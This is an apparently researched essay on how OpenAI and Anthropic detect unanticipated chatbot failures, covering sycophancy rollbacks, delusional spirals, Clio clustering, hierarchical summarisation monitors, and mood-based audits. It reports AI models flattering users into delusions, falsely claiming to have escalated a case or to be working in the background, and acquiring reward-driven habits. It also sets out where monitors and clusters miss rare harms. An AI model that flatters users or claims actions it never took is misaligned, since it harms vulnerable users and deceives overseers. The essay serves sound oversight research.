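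OpenAI launched the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had sycophancy problems. Neither post-mortem gives a sycophancy score for either version, so readers can't tell how much the rollback helped.

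OpenAI then began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

An open-ended check had thus picked up something before the launch, but it produced an impression rather than numbers like those from the A/B tests. A review of the conversations from the A/B tests might have shown how often the model flattered people. The post-mortems don't mention such a review, so we can only guess whether it would have changed the decision.

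### Early signs of delusional conversations

With ChatGPT's encouragement, some users had come to believe that they had made extraordinary discoveries. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, the original Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March 2025. The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human did and was explaining the universe's mysteries to them.

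OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. They wanted to know how a humanlike voice mode affected users' well-being, and found that it made no difference. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their conversations had more emotional content and sometimes included discussion of AI consciousness.

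The researchers published these findings the same month the emails arrived. They suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, according to three employees. OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

The study could not show that heavy use caused the bad outcomes, because people who are already unhappy may use ChatGPT more. But it gave OpenAI a reason to look more closely at very long conversations.

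### Classifiers run on Allan Brooks's transcript

Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in a ChatGPT conversation of more than a million words. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes how the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this.

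Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the whole transcript and ran classifiers on it that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had developed to study emotional well-being and released publicly in March 2025. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement". Futurism reports that more than 90% of its messages affirmed Brooks's uniqueness.

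So OpenAI already had categories for much of what went wrong, but it is less clear whether it was using them. It had called the collaboration with MIT a first step and had not committed to running the classifiers. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", but he had left OpenAI by January 2025 and may not have known what it was running that spring.

His result also doesn't show that the classifiers would have distinguished Brooks from other users, because the reports give no comparison with ordinary conversations. Suppose 700 in every million users are in a delusional spiral, and a classifier flags 85% of them and 5% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 595 real cases and about 50,000 other people, so only about one flag in 85 would be correct. Counting flags over a whole conversation should raise that share, since presumably few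 people get weeks of unbroken agreement.

Brooks also reported the problem to OpenAI directly. He contacted its support team repeatedly, described the psychological harm and included excerpts from the chats. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, with advice on personalisation settings, and staff did not escalate the case to the safety team. Better detection would not have fixed this part of the failure, because Brooks had already identified the conversation and the problem.

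Adler found another failure when he read the transcript. After Brooks realised that ChatGPT had been feeding his delusions, it told him it had submitted the conversation for human review as a "high-severity incident". OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT couldn't do this. This is a real case of a chatbot claiming an action it hadn't taken, like the invented emails in earlier examples. A classifier for agreement or for affirming someone's uniqueness isn't designed to detect such a claim. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found it so convincing that he had to check with the company, so a reviewer with only the text could easily have believed it.

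### Coding the logs of 19 users by hand

Brooks is one person, and his case received attention because it was extreme. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages in logs collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers developed their categories by reading the logs.

Five team members read samples from every log and three logs in full. They listed recurring themes, added others from clinical questionnaires and diagnostic criteria for psychosis, and tested the resulting labels, called codes, on sampled messages. When a language model's labels for a message differed from people's, the team revised the codes' definitions. After three rounds, it had reduced the 53 codes to 28.

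A version of Google's Gemini 3 then read every message, together with the three before it, and rated each code's fit from 0 to 10. For most codes, the researchers counted a score of at least 7 as a match. They required at least 9 for codes about harm and a few others, to raise precision.

To check the labels, the researchers compared them with their own on 560 messages. They used Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the observed agreement p_o for the agreement p_e expected by chance:

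κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The result was 0.566, while the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.613 on a related measure for several people. The model therefore agreed with the researchers nearly as much as they agreed among themselves, but neither figure is very high. For example, if two labellers each apply a code to 10% of messages, a kappa of 0.566 means that they agree on about 92% of all messages, but each marks only about 61% of the messages that the other marks.

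With that caveat, delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, close to Adler's figure for Brooks. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots' replies encouraged those thoughts in a third of cases.

These are not estimates of prevalence in ordinary traffic, because many participants came from a support group, some had appeared in news stories, and the researchers excluded logs without evidence of delusions. They also had no comparison group of healthy users, so sycophancy might be almost as common in chats that end well. The researchers write that their codes are not meant to be unique to delusional conversations.

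The study's method still suggests how a provider could turn an unfamiliar problem into a list of codes. People identified the harmful cases, researchers read them without a fixed set of categories and developed codes, and a model then applied those codes to far more text than the team could label. But the researchers chose the codes partly by how often each behaviour occurred, so a rare but serious one may have been left out. A window of four messages may also miss a belief that builds over several days.

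### OpenAI's mental-health categories of October 2025

On October 27, 2025, OpenAI published definitions and counts for three kinds of sensitive conversation. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company says that it worked with more than 170 clinicians and wrote taxonomies of both the conversations and the responses it wanted. It gave these estimates:

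| Signs in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the suicide row, the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Santa Clara University puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people show more than one kind of sign, so the rows can't be added together.

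OpenAI describes these as initial estimates that may change materially, and it gives no precision or recall for its detection. The 0.07% may not include someone like Brooks, because it covers possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania, and the taxonomy treats isolated delusions as a less severe signal.

The estimates count signs in what users write, not ChatGPT's failures. A person in a manic state may still get a good answer. For failures, OpenAI reports only relative changes, including a 65% fall in mental-health responses that did not fully meet its standards. That could mean a fall from 30% to 10.5%, or from 3% to about 1%. Santa Clara University notes Adler's warning that companies tend to publish figures that reflect well on them.

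OpenAI also added two tests to its standard set for future launches, one for emotional reliance and one for mental-health emergencies other than suicide. It already had baseline tests for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of test responses that did not break its policies, for the August version of ChatGPT's default model and the updated version of October 3:

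| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm, intent (existing) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 80.5% | 89.0% |

Of the 13 categories OpenAI listed, the August version scored lowest on the two new tests, which did not exist when that version launched. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so low initial scores were likely and are not strong evidence that models do worst where nobody measures them. The older tests were also hard by design, but OpenAI had presumably had more time to improve its models on them.

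OpenAI must have had some way of counting poor responses in mental-health emergencies before October, because after the August launch it claimed that GPT-5 had reduced them by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. But it had not yet made such a test a standard part of launches.

The clearest failure in Brooks's case was inaction, since published classifiers covered much of the behaviour and he had reported the harm himself. Across the whole user base, the problem was probably that OpenAI did not use the categories routinely. The Times, quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, concluded that OpenAI "did not see the scale at which disturbing conversations were happening". Regular counts could have shown that scale if the classifiers were accurate enough, but they would have helped only if somebody had acted on the results.

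An open-ended search might also have found these conversations, but not necessarily before the emails of March 2025. At the prevalence estimated that October, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one with possible signs of psychosis or mania. A reader who saw that message alone might mistake it for excitement about mathematics. OpenAI has since worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others. It has also announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

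### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

The goblin problem was much less serious and involved no harm for a classifier to detect. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) notes that no falling test score or unusual training metric revealed the habit.

The first investigation began in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

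Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, which both users and OpenAI's staff noticed. This time OpenAI compared groups of users and found that responses in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response, relative to all other responses, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high

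OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training outputs with and without the creature words on the same tasks. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI infers that the model carried the habit over from Nerdy responses to others, and that later training reinforced it by reusing outputs that contained the words. This explanation fits the data well, although a training run without the reward would have tested it more directly.

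OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction became public on GitHub before OpenAI explained it.

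Counting the word was easy once somebody had suggested it, but working out which other words belonged on the list still took investigation. OpenAI later identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, while most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate. It says the work produced new tools for auditing model behaviour, but the lasting change it describes is a way to investigate such patterns, not a new harm category.

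Reading random chats would probably not have revealed the habit much earlier. OpenAI does not publish how often responses mentioned goblins, but suppose one in 10,000 did before GPT-5.1. After a 175% rise, someone who read 1,000 random responses would still have about a 76% chance of seeing none. Comparing the frequency of every word between two model versions would be more promising, because nobody would have to think of goblins first. With a million responses from each version, the number mentioning goblins would rise from about 100 to 275, far more than chance would explain. But a new model changes the frequency of many other words, so somebody would still have to notice "goblin" and decide it was worth investigating.

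## Clustering and summarising Claude conversations at Anthropic

Anthropic staff can use a system named Clio to browse groups of similar conversations and look for patterns that nobody had thought to search for, whereas OpenAI could count goblins only after somebody had noticed them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the system in detail in *Clio*. Claude models summarise the conversations, software groups the summaries, and people look at the groups instead of the chats. The system has been called Anthropic Insights since August 24, 2026, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024).

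### How Clio groups conversations

Clio usually starts with a random sample of chats and extracts attributes, called "facets", from each one. Ordinary code can compute some facets, such as the number of turns. For others, the small model Claude 3 Haiku reads the conversation and answers a fixed question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" It answers in at most two sentences and leaves out names and other identifying details. For instance, when a WildChat user asked how to make a father in a Minecraft mod, the summary described a request for help creating a father character with that mod.

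Next, an embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Clio then groups them with k-means, a standard clustering method. Anthropic chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres among the summaries, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its summaries, and repeats. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

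Σᵢ ‖eᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Here eᵢ is the list of numbers for summary i, and μ_c(i) is the centre of that summary's cluster. Every summary ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles none of the others.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to the cluster's centre. The title should fit the first set and distinguish it from the second. The Minecraft chat went into a cluster titled "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design".

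A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so Claude also sorts them into a hierarchy. It looks at about 40 neighbouring clusters at a time and proposes broader categories for them. It then merges duplicate categories, assigns each cluster to the best match, and renames each category to fit the clusters it received. If there are L levels, each level is smaller than the one below by the same ratio:

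ratio = (n_top / n_base)^(1 / (L − 1))

In a three-level hierarchy with 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 categories at the top, the ratio between each level and the one below it is 0.1, so the middle level has about 100 categories.

Analysts explore the clusters as a map or a tree. They can colour them by another facet, such as language or the share of requests that Claude refused. If a cluster looks suspicious in a safety investigation, a few authorised staff can open the conversations behind it. Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on a cluster.

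Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 is for summarising them with Haiku. The estimate uses 2024 prices and assumes an average of 1,000 tokens per conversation. At that rate, processing 10 million conversations a day would cost a provider about $4,900 daily.

### Tests on synthetic and real chats

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated chats with known topics. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning and investment, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each one and write the chats. This produced 19,476 chats in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered them without being given the categories. The researchers then supplied the 20 category names, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of them. The assignments were 94% accurate, compared with 5% for random guessing.

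On a second set, with 19,488 chats about harmful subjects in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think Claude's evasiveness explains much of the drop, since Claude had to write the harmful chats as well as summarise them. Some of the categories also overlapped.

This is good evidence that Clio can sort common topics, but it does not measure recall for unlisted harms. Clio had the correct list of broad categories for the last step, and each category in the first set contained almost 1,000 chats on average. A harm that occurs in 20 chats out of 100,000 would be much harder to find. The categories also described what users asked about, so the test does not show whether Clio would detect a mistake in Claude's answers.

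Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on the same chats without supplying any categories. Most of the resulting groups were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics went into a group titled "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". An analyst looking for propaganda could easily skip that group.

Staff also checked each step on real conversations. They compared 200 summaries with the original chats and judged 96% accurate. Most errors were in long conversations on several topics, where the summary sometimes left out some of the user's requests but usually kept the most harmful one. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, on average 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

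### Abuse that no single chat reveals

Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam. One large cluster contained conversations from many accounts, all asking Claude for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, because asking for keywords is ordinary marketing work. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were engaged in coordinated abuse, and removed them.

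Clio found this coordinated abuse by comparing conversations across accounts. A harm classifier that scores one conversation at a time would have had nothing to flag, however well it was trained. Anthropic's policy already banned coordinated abuse, so this type of failure was not new.

In a similar case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. In another, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues add that several of these operations varied their text enough to evade simple string matching, but that Clio still grouped them by meaning.

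The Clio paper does not estimate how many such networks Clio missed. A spammer's conversations might never form a noticeable cluster if they were spread over hundreds of unrelated topics. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help people work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer, and it used Clio to group a large sample of the conversations in which Claude did so. Staff used the results to refine their safety measures and act against some accounts, but Tamkin and colleagues don't name any new type of harm that the staff found. Before the US elections that year, Anthropic also used Clio to group conversations about politics. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign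 material, which its policy already prohibited.

Clio's published safety findings are therefore strong evidence that it can find listed kinds of abuse where classifiers miss them, but much weaker evidence that it finds unknown types of failure. Anthropic may have found some and kept them private, since describing a new kind of misuse could help others copy it.

### Gaps in Anthropic's safety classifiers

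Because Clio covers conversations that the safety classifiers did not flag, Anthropic could use it to look for the classifiers' mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues randomly sampled 500,000 conversations from two weeks in October and November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each one a "concern score" from 1 (completely benign) to 5 (extremely concerning). The researchers then compared each cluster's average concern score with the classifiers' flag rate for that cluster.

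The correlation across clusters was 0.71. Its square is about 0.50, so a straight line based on the concern scores would account for about half of the variation in flag rates. The researchers then looked at clusters where the two measures disagreed:

| Kind of conversation | Result from the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Translations of sexually explicit text | Often missed |
| "Uncensored" novels with extreme sex and violence | 60% flagged |
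| Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes | 31% flagged |
| Résumés and job applications | Often flagged in error |
| Programming questions related to security | Often flagged in error |
| Combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons* | Often flagged in error |

Résumés may have caused mistakes because they contain a lot of personal information, as do conversations in which someone is trying to track another person. The *Dungeons & Dragons* statistics list weapons, attacks and damage, which a classifier could label as violent if it does not recognise the game. The translations are an unfamiliar form of sexually explicit content, which Anthropic already had a rule against.

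Some of the conversations in that cluster may have been harmless, so the 31% is not the classifiers' recall for harmful role-play. A missed flag also doesn't mean that Claude wrote what the user wanted, since it may have refused.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers treated the concern score as the ground truth. They had compared it with people's ratings on 200 conversations and found a high rank correlation of 0.84. But Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged half of those conversations. Ranking a flagged chat above a random one is easier than ranking two ordinary chats, so the correlation might well be lower on a purely random sample.

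When the score and the classifiers disagree, either could be wrong. The *Dungeons & Dragons* case is convincing because a question about a paladin's armour class is clearly harmless. The role-play case is less clear, because the right answer depends on what Anthropic's policy allows in fiction.

Averages over clusters can also hide errors. If 30 of a cluster's 100 conversations break the rules and the classifiers flag 30 of the other 70 instead, the flag rate looks right although every flag is wrong.

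This comparison, like the one between two toxicity classifiers on WildChat, cannot reveal a failure that neither method measures. The examples in the concern prompt range from a chat about favourite books to explicit threats of violence, so a false claim to have sent an email would probably get a concern score of 1 and no flag.

### Questions that people still have to write

Clio works without a predefined list of topics, but someone still has to choose the question that Claude answers about each conversation. For the question about the user's request, Clio also supplies the first words of the answer: "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". If a user asks Claude to email an invoice and Claude falsely claims to have done it, the answer will probably continue with "send an invoice to a client" and omit the false claim. Clustering the answers cannot then recover it.

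An analyst could instead ask, "Did the assistant claim to have done something it could not do?" That would find false email claims, but it is a predefined category phrased as a question. "What, if anything, went wrong in this conversation?" is more open, though Claude would still have to recognise the failure from the transcript alone.

People also choose which conversations to analyse. For the election run, Claude first judged whether each conversation related to US politics, voting or the election, "even if only loosely". The computer-use run included only conversations in which Claude had identified computer use. These filters are broad, and they make sense when a company has a particular worry. But they fix the subjects in advance and leave only the naming of clusters open, so the runs could find unexpected harms only within those subjects.

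Anthropic (2026) learned more about the effect of wording when it let outsiders write the questions. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received cluster descriptions and counts but not the conversations, so they could not check by reading whether a badly phrased question had put conversations in misleading categories.

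They therefore tried their questions first on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a misphrased prompt had distorted them.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives advice on reading such results. It warns mainly about questions that require an answer for every conversation. If a researcher asks what Claude did wrong in each chat, Claude will name something even when it behaved well. If 1,000 of 100,000 chats contained a real problem, the question would return 100,000 problems, 99% of them trivial or invented. Anthropic recommends adding an option such as "nothing notable"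 or first selecting conversations with a separate classifier.

The cluster titles can exaggerate too. Anthropic prompts Claude to describe harmful subjects plainly and to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, which should improve recall but reduce precision. In Anthropic's examples, a title may describe agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without hedging as "overconfidence". Anthropic also notes that its 2024 accuracy figures covered only conversation topics. They do not apply to questions about Claude's behaviour or a user's emotions, which are the most relevant to finding chatbot failures.

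Cluster sizes are an unreliable measure of prevalence. Two runs on the same data will produce different clusters, so a cluster that grows from 200 chats in May to 300 in June may only have gained chats that the May run would have put in a similar cluster. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure prevalence and open-ended clusters to learn what each category contains.

### Why single cases disappear in clusters

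Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so it usually groups such a conversation with others that are only loosely similar. If a cluster has 200 conversations and Claude reads 50 of their summaries to write the title, there is a 75% chance that it doesn't read the unusual one. Even if it does, it is instructed to choose a title that reflects most of the summaries.

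Rare failures pose the same difficulty even when there are many of them. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000,000 chats contained false email claims. If Clio divides the chats into 5,000 clusters of 200, and the false claims are spread evenly over 20 clusters about business email, each of those 20 clusters has ten. Of the 50 summaries used to write each title, two or three on average would come from affected chats. The clusters would presumably have titles such as "Write and send business emails", even if all of the affected chats' summaries mentioned the false claim.

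A failure in a long conversation can also go unnoticed because Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster. According to Anthropic, about 10% of Claude.ai conversations covered several topics as of May 2026. If a user spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then asks one question about medicine, the chat will probably go into a cluster about spreadsheets.

In its ordinary research, Anthropic removes clusters with too few conversations or accounts, so that a description cannot point to one person or a small group. A model also removes descriptions that contain private information. Anthropic drops both safeguards in safety runs because investigators need to find small groups of abusers and trace their accounts. It limits access to these runs to a small number of authorised staff. A safety run can therefore include a cluster of conversations from three accounts, which a research run would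 exclude. Dropping the safeguards does not help investigators find a single harmful chat inside a large, ordinary cluster.

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested the effect of a minimum cluster size on 3,000 synthetic conversations. Publishing only clusters with at least 25 conversations reduced the number of clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32. Mehta had planted traceable strings in the conversations to measure leaks, and the number of these in published clusters fell by only 7%, from 1,835 to 1,699, so the minimum probably removed a much smaller share of the conversations than of the clusters. That is a reasonable loss in a study of common uses, but a new failure is likely to start out in a small cluster, which the minimum would remove.

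Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small to publish. This keeps their conversations in the data but can combine unrelated activities under one title. Anthropic also plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies with outside researchers. In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that a local copy of Clio could leak private details from synthetic chats despite its layered safeguards. A later audit for Anthropic found no violation, but Annamalai et al. dispute that this rules out such leaks.

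### Rating conversations for disempowerment before clustering them

One way to keep rare cases from disappearing is to rate every conversation for a particular problem and cluster descriptions of the problem instead of the topic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, took this approach with 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai. They wanted to know how often Claude might "disempower" its users, and they defined three forms of this in advance:

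- Reality distortion, in which the conversation could lead the user to false beliefs.
- Value judgment distortion, in which the user leaves moral judgments to Claude.
- Action distortion, in which the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values.

The researchers measured the potential for each form of disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what the user believed or did afterwards. They also rated conditions that might make it more likely, such as the user being vulnerable.

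Severe reality distortion potential was the most common severe form, but it appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the sample. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in about one in 300, or roughly 5,000. Clustering descriptions of the behaviour grouped cases like these together, whereas an ordinary Clio run would scatter them across clusters about relationships, health, religion and other subjects.

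In one cluster, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users, with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before sending them, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Users appeared to send the messages with little or no change. In other conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution or told users that someone in their lives was "toxic" or "narcissistic". A few transcripts contained evidence of actual harm, such as users who sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it because the words did not sound like their own.

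A conventional harm classifier would probably flag few of these conversations, because a romantic message looks harmless and advice to leave a partner can be good advice. The researchers had to write a new definition before they could count such cases, and clustering then revealed the forms they took. Anthropic later recommended much the same approach to its outside partners.

The definitions also limited what the study could find. Losing a skill does not count as disempowerment on its own, so a student who never learns to write because Claude writes every essay might not be counted. A false claim to have sent an email could arguably count as reality distortion, since the user ends up believing something untrue, but that would depend on how the model applied the definition. Privacy restrictions also confined the analysis to single transcripts, so it missed dependence that builds up over many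 short chats.

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, particularly after May 2025. The timing coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to any model. The people who submit feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The trend is therefore weak evidence about Claude's behaviour, and it doesn't show how common disempowerment potential is among all users.

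In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. OpenAI's sycophantic version of GPT-4o also did well in tests based on user ratings. A provider that looks for failures mainly in thumbs-down conversations would find fewer of these cases than if it read rated conversations at random.

Anthropic's caution about exaggerated titles also applies here, since Claude wrote the cluster descriptions. These descriptions are better evidence that the patterns exist than of how severe a typical case is. The ratings give a clearer idea of frequency, although what counts as "severe" depends on the researchers' definitions and Claude's judgment.

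### Hierarchical summarisation of a user's activity

Clio compares many users, but an investigator may need to know what one account has been doing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) presents a method for this, which Anthropic developed to monitor the feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A single click on a website button looks the same whether the user who asked for it is testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

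The method has two stages. First, a model summarises each interaction, including text and screenshots. It can reduce hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, recording what the user wanted, any real-world outcomes, and details such as the language. Then a model reads hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. The report lists the kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.

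The prompt includes a list of harms, divided into tiers with examples, and the model assigns a tier to what it finds. Staff use the tiers to decide which reports to read. This part of the method is a classifier that also gives a longer explanation. The prompt also includes an instruction to flag overtly harmful use that the list doesn't cover, which makes part of the search open-ended.

The open instruction filled at least one gap in the list of harms. The system flagged attempts to buy chemicals and components for explosives, which the list had not explicitly covered.

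It is less clear that the system found a danger among real users. Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from the activity of known red-teamers (people who test a system by trying to misuse it), the most harmful behaviour they saw was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. The attempts to buy bomb materials would be worse than spam, so they probably came from red-teamers. Explosives, like the rear-end collisions in the dashcam study, are also probably well covered in a language model's training data.

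The instruction also concerns harmful use by people. If Claude falsely claimed to have submitted a form, the summary might record the wrong outcome, but the instruction would give the model little reason to flag the user's account.

This method is better than Clio at keeping a single serious event. The model looks for harm in each interaction before combining it with others, so one attempt to buy explosives can reach the final report even if the user's other 299 interactions were ordinary. However, the method is more expensive. At the price Tamkin and colleagues give for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $3 per million input tokens, reading a 100,000-token interaction would cost about 30 cents. That is around 600 times Clio's average cost per conversation, mostly because the text is much longer and the model is more expensive.

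### How reliable the summaries are

Anthropic's staff compared summaries of individual interactions, drawn from both real traffic and internal red-teaming, with the originals. They rated accuracy and completeness on a four-point scale of "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" and "No". Sumers and colleagues report that 96% of the summaries were accurate enough to judge harm, meaning a rating of "Mostly" or better, and 98% were complete enough. They don't report how many summaries the staff checked.

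These scores are high, but they apply only to the first stage. If omissions occurred at the average rate, a report on a user with 300 interactions would draw on about six incomplete summaries. Usually that would not matter, because misuse such as a click farm leaves evidence in hundreds of interactions, but detecting a single attempt to buy explosives may depend on one summary.

The second stage is harder to check. A reviewer first read the report on a user. If it seemed to indicate a violation, the reviewer read the interactions it cited and a random sample of the user's other interactions. This can reveal false alarms, and the random sample offers some protection against selective citations. But if a report made an abusive user look innocent, the reviewer had no reason to read the interactions. Anthropic measured precision and recall against the reviewers' judgments but published neither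 figure. Recall measured this way would leave out these users.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the approach independently in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They had language models monitor AI agents carrying out malicious tasks on a computer. The monitors detected an average of 77% of the tasks, and hierarchical summarisation improved performance by up to 13%. The researchers called the approach promising but still considered monitoring unreliable.

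All the tasks in that measurement were malicious, so the figures measure recall but not false alarms. A monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The test may understate the method's value, since each trial covered one task and the second stage is most useful when a pattern emerges over hundreds of interactions. But the tasks belonged to familiar categories, such as stealing passwords and disrupting a system. Recall could be much lower for a harm that the monitor's instructions don't mention.

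## Open-ended audits of ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI

OpenAI has published two methods for finding failures in ChatGPT conversations that were not defined in advance. One uses language models to find conversations in which the user's mood got worse and assess whether ChatGPT caused the change. The other replays old conversations through an unreleased model so that staff can look for new failures before users encounter them.

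### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

People often react when a chatbot lets them down, even if they don't say exactly what went wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search based on these reactions. Reasoning models, called AI judges, read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether ChatGPT might have caused the change by doing something misaligned (roughly, something it should not have done). If so, they explain the problem and quote the evidence. Models then cluster these explanations to find common themes.

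Sheahan gives seven examples, including these:

- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and asked where the work was, and ChatGPT admitted that it couldn't do it.
- A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, without suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported losing all their data.
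- ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking permission for the next obvious step instead of taking it. The user eventually told it not to continue.

In the Excel case, the user's complaint contained information missing from the code. A judge who saw only the request and the macro could reasonably have approved the answer, since the user might have wanted to delete whole rows. A classifier that scores each reply as ChatGPT writes it can't use a complaint that arrives ten minutes later.

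The judges have no preset list of failure types, so they can name the failures they find in their own words. However, conversations are selected only when the user's mood visibly drops.

Sheahan reports that conversations with this symptom are roughly twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec. A reviewer who reads them will find violations faster, but most violations may still lie elsewhere. Let s be the share of all conversations in which the user's mood worsens. If violations are twice as common in these conversations as in the rest, the search can reach this share of the conversations with violations:

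2s / (2s + (1 − s)) = 2s / (1 + s)

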